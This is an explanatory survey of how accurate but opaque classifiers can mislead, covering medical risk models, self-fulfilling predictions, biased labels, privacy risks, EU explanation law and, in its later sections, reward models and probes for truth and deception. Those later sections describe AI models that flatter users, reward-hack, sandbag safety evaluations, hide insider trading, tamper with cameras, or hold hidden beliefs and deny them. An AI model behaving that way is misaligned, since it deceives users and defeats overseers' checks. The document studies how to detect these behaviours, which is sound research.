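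Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over the whole period, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true effect could be considerable or close to nothing. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk recordings, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69.

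Trials like this are rare. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, notes that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI aimed mainly to reduce deaths. This trial was also the only randomised trial in the August 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* to report fewer deaths as its main outcome.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the alerts saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which is a likely reason. But no group received warnings about patients chosen at random, so the trial can't separate the benefit of accurate predictions from the benefit of reminding doctors to look again.

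An informative prediction doesn't always produce a benefit. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial with 23,745 participants, in which a model selected people to test for an irregular heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed this or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the model's group and 4.93% of those in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the high-risk people who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. The model may have identified suitable people, but many weren't tested. The higher figure isn't a fair comparison, because people who agree to a test may differ from those who don't.

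### Why a trial result may not carry over

A trial measures the average effect of using one version of a model in particular hospitals, compared with the care those hospitals would otherwise give. Suppose an alert can help only if it identifies a patient in danger, a doctor responds and the response works. Then

benefit = share of patients correctly flagged × chance that a doctor acts × benefit of acting.

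If the model correctly flags 10% of patients, doctors act on 70% of those alerts, and acting lowers a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, the overall death rate falls by 0.7 points. In another hospital, doctors with too many alerts might act on only 20%, and the benefit would fall to 0.2 points. If the intensive care unit is full, acting on an alert may achieve very little. A test of accuracy at the new hospital would check only how well the model flags patients. This is one reason why, as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) points out, high diagnostic accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes.

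The model may also be less accurate with different machines or patients. The electrocardiogram trial took place in only two hospitals, both in Taiwan. The benefit also depends on the usual care. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each breast x-ray, so a system that replaces the second reader wouldn't save as much work there.

The software may also have changed since MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and the trial's final results appeared only in 2026. A hospital that buys a newer version can't assume it will make the same errors as the old one, even if it is more accurate on average.

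Hospitals can deal with some of this by running a model on their own patients without showing doctors the results, and then introducing it in randomly chosen wards first. An explanation would make this easier. If doctors knew which signs in an electrocardiogram the model relied on, they could check whether their machines recorded those signs and whether their patients had other conditions that produce them. Without that knowledge, they have to remeasure the model's performance whenever something that might matter changes.

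## When acting on an unexplained prediction does harm

An accurate classifier can do harm in several ways. Its predictions may depend on how people acted in the past, so they may mislead anyone who plans to act differently. Acting on a prediction may make it come true. The label may measure something other than what users care about. The model may also reveal facts that people never chose to disclose.

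### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk to hospital and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers still decided that the network was too risky to use on patients.

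The warning came from another model in the project, which learned a list of readable rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could see that one of its rules gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the others.

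Suppose that 30% of patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, and that the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records show that

P(death | asthma) = 5%.

But a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs to know that

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 30%.

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for people with asthma will do very well on held-out patients from the same hospitals. But if doctors use it to send people with asthma home, six times as many of them will die.

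The readable rule showed the researchers how the model used asthma in its predictions. They could see why this was dangerous only because they also knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

The researchers could have fixed this fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they withheld the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

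Later work suggests that they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small table for some pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Doctors can plot each f and see how much, say, a patient's age adds to the risk. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and it gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they get treatment sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to these conditions and suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned the same patterns, but that nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rules about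 them. A readable model can therefore reveal one fault in the data but not others.

The best defence of the original prediction is that it correctly says what will happen to patients under the usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the uncorrected model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know this. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

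Repairing the model depends on medical judgement. Setting the weight for asthma to zero removes the false reassurance, but it doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who stay at home, because the records contain few such people. Other features, such as wheezing, may also carry some of the same information.

### Predictions that make themselves true

If a hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, more of them would die than the model predicted, so the hospital's managers might notice the mistake. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* calls this a self-defeating prophecy and contrasts it with predictions of unemployment, which can be self-fulfilling. The harm from a self-fulfilling prediction is harder to detect because it makes the model look more accurate.

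Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, and a model flags 100 of them as likely to die. With treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would die. The hospital decides that treating the flagged patients is futile and stops treating them, and all 100 die.

| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 20 | 20 |
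| Precision (share of flagged patients who die) | 60% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The decision killed 40 people, but every measure of the model's performance improved. A manager who saw only the last three rows would probably recommend the model to other hospitals.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful, and work out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse. Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone, and now treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. If the treatment helps every group, the patients who lose it will do worse, and the AUROC won't fall.

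In one hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each patient's tumour is growing, and treats only those it predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would help most.

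The problem is that the hospital's doctors overlooked a fact about tumours. Making this model easier to understand wouldn't solve it, because the model uses a single feature and everybody can see which one.

The proofs assume that patients differ in one yes/no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the result shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. They also note that doctors already use prognostic scores in one type of lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

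A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps patients. Suppose that 60 of the 100 flagged patients would die without treatment, and that doctors respond to the warning by giving them a drug that saves 40 of the 60. Now 20 flagged patients die, the same number as among the unflagged patients. The model's precision falls to 20% and its AUROC to 0.5, so it looks no better than chance. A hospital that monitored only these figures might withdraw the model, even though its warnings had led doctors to save 40 lives.

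Comparing the predicted risks with actual death rates helps somewhat. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that, for example, 60% of patients given a 60% risk die. In the table, the death rate among flagged patients rises from 60% to 100%, which should alarm anyone who checks. But if engineers respond by retraining the model on the new records, it will learn to predict a 100% risk. It will then be perfectly calibrated, and the doctors will seem to have even better grounds for withholding treatment.

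Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as they did before, or they have changed the treatment only for patients it doesn't affect.

Doctors can still use predictions of death, but the result depends on what they do with them. In the electrocardiogram trial, for example, doctors gave high-risk patients more care, and fewer of them died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial here too, in which some doctors have access to the model and others don't.

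### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial models to select patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, but users took the risk scores it produced as a measure of how ill the patient was likely to be.

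Cost was a misleading substitute for illness. Ill people generally need more treatment, but Black patients had less access to it, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified people for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

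An ordinary accuracy test couldn't have revealed the bias, because the test labels were also costs, and the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias only by comparing the scores with separate evidence of illness, such as laboratory results.

Obermeyer, quoted in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, says developers should audit such models before using them on patients, not abandon them. When his team kept the same inputs and training method but changed the label to a combination of cost and health, the excess of illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. This result strongly supports his view, but a label based on health records misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care.

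### Whether to base decisions on predictions about individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think such problems have more fundamental causes than a badly chosen label. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. Examples include predicting which defendants will be arrested again or which job applicants will perform well. They collected 47 possible applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely examined eight of the most consequential.

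They raise seven objections and report at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. Several would apply even to very accurate predictions:

- A good prediction may not indicate a good decision. A student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't help.
- The decision may change the outcome. A defendant with a high risk score may have to pay higher bail, which can itself make another offence more likely.
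- The label may be a poor substitute for what matters. Courts want to prevent crime, but the records show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score, without changing the risk that the score is supposed to measure.
- People can't effectively challenge a decision that nobody can explain to them, and a proper system of appeals would use up much of the money that automation saves.

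Other objections are about accuracy. The company Epic claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but an independent study measured 0.63.

The remaining objection, that predictions can treat groups unfairly, has a mathematical basis. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 will be arrested again, and in group B, 20 will be. A model flags 60% of these people in each group, and 60% of everyone it flags is arrested again, so it seems to treat the groups alike. It flags 50 people in group A, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 8 of them wrongly. A person who won't be arrested again therefore has a 40% chance (20 out of 50) of being wrongly flagged in group A and a 10% chance (8 out of 80) in group B. Unless the predictions are perfect, developers can equalise these false alarm rates only by making another measure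 unequal. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing between these measures is a political decision.

"Against Predictive Optimization" rejects the idea that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough to choose the best action. It found no application in which people could choose the best action without causal knowledge. It concludes that any use of predictive optimization should count as illegitimate unless its developers can show how they avoid the flaws it describes.

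One reply is that the alternatives have serious flaws too. Wang and colleagues themselves summarise Johnson and Zhang's argument that officials often write eligibility rules with vague goals and crude categories, and rarely test whether the rules work. Human judges are inconsistent. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that using a model to decide which defendants to release before trial could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That figure comes from a simulation, but rejecting every such model could also leave people in jail unnecessarily.

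Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that a simple formula worked out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to compare the options in each case instead of presuming that one is wrong. Eight applications, chosen partly for their importance, can't establish how often the objections hold elsewhere.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) also questions general rules of this kind, arguing that a blanket distinction between predictive and diagnostic tools is too crude to settle what is morally wrong. It compares software that predicts where crimes will happen with software that detects crimes on video. This isn't a direct reply to Wang and colleagues, because its predictive policing example concerns neighbourhoods, which their definition leaves out.

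It is reasonable to ask developers for evidence before they use a model on people, but accuracy alone isn't the right evidence. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly recommends designing and evaluating such models as interventions.

### Sexual orientation and photographs

One of Sullivan's examples, the network that predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, comes from *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the network picked out the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. It was less accurate for women, but still much more accurate than people.

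In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell disputed the theory that the network detects the effects of prenatal hormones on the face. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found differences in grooming and style that a photograph would show. For example, straight women were more likely to wear eyeshadow. Seven yes/no questions, mostly about make-up, hair and glasses, were enough to tell which of two women was a lesbian about 70% of the time. The critics also suggested that straight men more often photograph themselves from slightly below. This makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a network's predictions could easily depend on camera angle rather than face shape.

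John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) supports parts of both accounts. Using 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, Leuner confirmed that networks could predict sexual orientation, though less accurately for men. A model given only heavily blurred faces was right 63% of the time for men and 72% for women, so much of the signal doesn't depend on fine details of the face. But changing a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or pose did not alter the networks' predictions, which is hard to explain if the networks relied mainly on any one of these. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the face itself.

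A network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs threatens privacy whether it detects hormones, haircuts or camera angles. Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, so someone with the photographs and the network could raise the estimated probability that each of those men was gay from 7% to 47%. The network was trained on photographs of people who had stated their orientation on dating sites, but it can expose others who have told nobody.

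Of those 100 men, 53 were straight, which is a good reason not to believe the network's answer about a particular man. But this inaccuracy gives little protection in a country that punishes homosexuality, where officials might question all 100, and the straight men would suffer too.

The explanation does affect what people can do to protect themselves. If the signal came from grooming or camera angles, they could change those, and the network might fail on passport photographs, but they could do very little about bone structure.

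Models that predict a patient's race from an x-ray create the same risk, since people who agree to a lung scan haven't agreed to reveal anything else. People can also misuse a model that predicts toxicity by using it to find harmful substances instead of avoiding them.

### What European law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, and a second court asked the EU's highest court what a proper explanation would contain.

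The judges ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible as an explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

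This is a right to an explanation of the model's mechanism. A company might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had earned €200 more a month. She could then check whether the company had her income right and challenge the decision. She still wouldn't know whether people with higher incomes are more likely to pay their phone bills, or why. The company could work out the €200 by changing the input and running the model again, without understanding the model's weights. The ruling therefore doesn't prohibit black boxes, although describing the principles a large network applies could be difficult.

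A right to have decisions explained also does little to help people when a model infers their secrets but nobody makes a decision about them. Other parts of the GDPR are more relevant. In 2022 the same court held, in case C-184/20, that data that indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation have the same special protection as data that state it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. People significantly affected by an organisation's decision can ask it what part a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without one. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential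 services. Many medical models are high-risk because they are part of a regulated medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason alone.

The current status of this right is confusing. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

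But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. Until they apply, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, and it isn't clear whether a court would agree. The postponed rules also include the duty of AI suppliers to give customers instructions for interpreting a system's output. A bank that accepts its duty under Article 86 today may therefore have to explain a decision before its supplier is required to give it the information to do so.

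## Classifiers trained to judge AI systems

Developers also train classifiers to judge other AI systems, for example to tell whether a chatbot's answer is good or whether one of its statements is deceptive. Nobody can write down a rule for either, so developers rely on labelled examples. As with labelled x-rays, many different rules fit the same labels. People may also choose an answer for reasons they don't record, or be unable to check it. They may label a statement based on what they told the model to do, which isn't necessarily what it was trying to do.

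### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores the quality of an answer. To train one, developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes the standard way to turn scores into a prediction of that choice, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

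Suppose a user asks why their bread didn't rise and suggests the oven was too hot. Answer A says the yeast was probably dead, and answer B agrees with the user. If the reward model gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.5, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. If the person does choose A, the loss is −ln(0.82), or 0.20. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70, and training lowers the first score and raises the second. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction.

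*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels show which answer people prefer but not why. Someone might choose an answer because it is correct, because it is longer or because it sounds more confident.

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even if people always choose the correct answer. Suppose they label 100 pairs of answers, and the user had suggested one answer in each pair. If the users were right 80 times, a reward model that scores only agreement with the user will match 80% of the labels. Agreement is also useful evidence when the model can't otherwise identify the correct answer, so training tends to raise the scores of answers that agree with the user.

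*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. It used questions for which the models gave the correct answer the highest score when the user made no suggestion, so they could evidently identify the correct answers. After the researchers added users' suggestions, the scores of all five models showed significant sycophancy, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

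*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers added a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. A standard reward model trained on this data was generally less accurate on ordinary examples than the alternatives they tested.

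An answer's length can bias a reward model's score in either direction. Reward models often favour longer answers, but *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers to mathematical problems.

### Training a chatbot to maximise the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scored only agreement, the chatbot would learn to agree with all 100 users in the example and would get a perfect score, even though 20 of its answers would be wrong.

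A test on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this, because the pairs predate the training that changed the chatbot's answers. RLHF creates its own distribution shift by searching for answers that score well, including those that score well for the wrong reason. Engineers call the result reward hacking.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the original data. It also argues that correcting one bias may strengthen another. If a reward model relies on several features correlated with quality, a penalty on length may push the chatbot towards sycophancy or a more confident tone.

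Some corrections also remove useful information, since people sometimes want a long answer. The paper describes two methods that weakened the link between length and score but made the reward model less accurate overall. Its failure rate more than doubled on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

*From Constitutions to Control* used a more readable reward model, which adds up weighted scores for different behaviours. The researchers fitted it to preferences from Gemma, a Google language model guided with the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Like the doctors who found the weight for asthma in the pneumonia model, the researchers could see the problem and change the weight. A larger penalty made ratings of the same content depend much less on whether users said they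 liked it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People can often discover that a reward model is sycophantic by checking the answers themselves. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what happens when people can't check.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions that lead to a video people will like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so people would like to extract that information.

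They could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But they can label only the cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal activity implies about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

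| What happens | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and makes the camera show a diamond | None, or a mistaken "yes" | No | Yes |

The reporters have the same loss on the first two rows. If people mistakenly label the third case "yes", the human simulator fits the labels better.

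The argument has three premises: the predictor contains the relevant information, people can't reliably label the hard cases, and training could produce a human simulator. The third is the least certain. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, so they conclude only that people can't count on getting the translator. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

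#### Proposed remedies

One approach is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise.

AI assistants could help people understand more tricks, but training a network to predict may take fewer resources than acquiring knowledge through any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaFold might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People could search for the changes to their model of the world that would most improve their predictions, but the best model might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond".

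The other approach is to add a penalty during training that favours the translator.

| What to penalise | Why it might work | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex |
| Computing time | Simulating a person's reasoning takes work | The reasoning needed for the training cases may be easy |
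| Relying on the final video | The predictor works out that a theft happens before it works out the whole video | It may be clear even earlier that nobody will notice a theft |
| Working with many predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator could recognise that predictor and give nonsense answers with others |
| Inconsistent answers | A simulator may report tampering only when it is obvious | A more elaborate simulator could make its answers consistent |

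Christiano and colleagues are most hopeful about penalising computing time. They can't rule out a dataset for which the translator would need less computing time, but they don't have one.

#### Objections to the argument

In their examples, Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and human reasoning as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They acknowledge that real neural networks are messier, but think the messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier and that a dependable method should at least work in simple cases.

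"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any method as soon as one plausible failure can be imagined, a standard that few useful medical tests would meet. Its reason is that methods that work on current AI systems may stop working, with little warning, soon after the systems surpass people. This is a good reason to study the worst case, but it doesn't show that the worst case is likely. Extra cameras might be enough in practice, and networks might usually learn direct translation.

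The basic argument doesn't depend on Bayes nets or the worst case, though. It needs only two reporters that agree wherever people can label.

### Probes for truth

Researchers have had a similar problem with language models. They train probes on a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones, hoping to detect when the model states something it represents as false.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one such method for a model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other subjects were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the network layer used. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

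The probes had apparently learned a feature that matched truth only in simple positive sentences. More varied data could rule out that feature, but Levinstein and Herrmann think others would remain. For example, a probe might detect whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed". Researchers would need true statements that few people believe to distinguish this from truth, and those are hard to label with confidence.

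Another method, contrast-consistent search, avoids labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and to keep both away from 0.5. But for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1.

"True and commonly believed" therefore passes the consistency check just as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The probes had mostly learned to recognise negation.

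An accurate probe may also extract information that the model doesn't use, and Levinstein and Herrmann think such information may not count as a belief. They compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, which gives excellent forecasts that the uncle himself doesn't believe.

Later results are more encouraging. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier designed to overcome the problem with negation was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions that something inside a model should meet to count as a belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tested large models against those conditions. Changing a model's activity along the direction a probe had found reliably changed the model's behaviour, as in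 the Othello experiment, but the probes' answers were only moderately coherent.

### Probes for deception

A person or system can deceive by omission, or say something false by mistake, so detecting false statements is not the same as detecting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive.

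*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Researchers insert a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the model's answer after one of two instructions. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". They record the model's internal activity as it processes the answer, leaving out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) so that the probe can't simply rely on whether the fact is true. The probe, a logistic regression, then learns to tell from this activity which instruction came before the answer.

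Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on quite different behaviour. In one test, the model acted as a trading bot that had used an illegal tip and then had to report to its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that, of the several types of probe compared, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive answers from unrelated text.

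The original paper also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

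Natarajan and colleagues tried the same instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2, with ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, but 0.518 for sandbagging and 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was available. However, a probe trained on one kind of deception often failed to detect another.

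They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test results.

### What the labels record

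The labels in this method record which instruction the model was given. A model told to pretend to be deceptive may not intend to deceive anyone, and the statement about whales is true, so it doesn't deceive anyone either.

Some datasets have stricter labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one part of Liars' Bench in which a reply counts as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rules out ignorance but doesn't establish what the model was trying to do.

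Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai had also worked on the original probes. They give three main reasons:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise just be reacting to the name. To find out, researchers have to test whether its behaviour changes with what the other person is likely to believe.
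- The model may be playing a role. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. It described its own posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience.
- The instructions may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. Its statement that it is Qwen may therefore be an honest mistake.

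In another example, a user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help them build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A deceptive model would presumably not have disclosed this. Cooney and colleagues later ran an automated check on a dataset of this kind. The result differed from the label for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

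Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intention, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. This is good evidence when it contains a plan to deceive, but it won't reveal deception that the model doesn't write down. Researchers could also train a known belief into a model, but they would have to check that the training had worked. They could avoid artificial scenarios by observing natural behaviour, but that behaviour is at least as hard to label.

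They accept that detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic deception. Their objection is that nobody can currently confirm it.

### Tests of generalisation in 2026

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to make better examples. They trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or habits and to deny them. One model assumed every user was female. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it didn't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and found that the belief usually affected other tasks too.

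Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The probe still tended to give lies higher scores, but the threshold no longer separated them from honest answers. It also did badly when the researchers produced the gender behaviour with instructions instead of training, so it seems to miss this type of lie however it arises.

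Another probe uses the model's internal activity as it answers the question "Did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had used that written reasoning to select the examples.

Some tests of generalisation are too easy. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly recognised lies about science and history. But all the lies used the same template, which the probe may have learned to detect.

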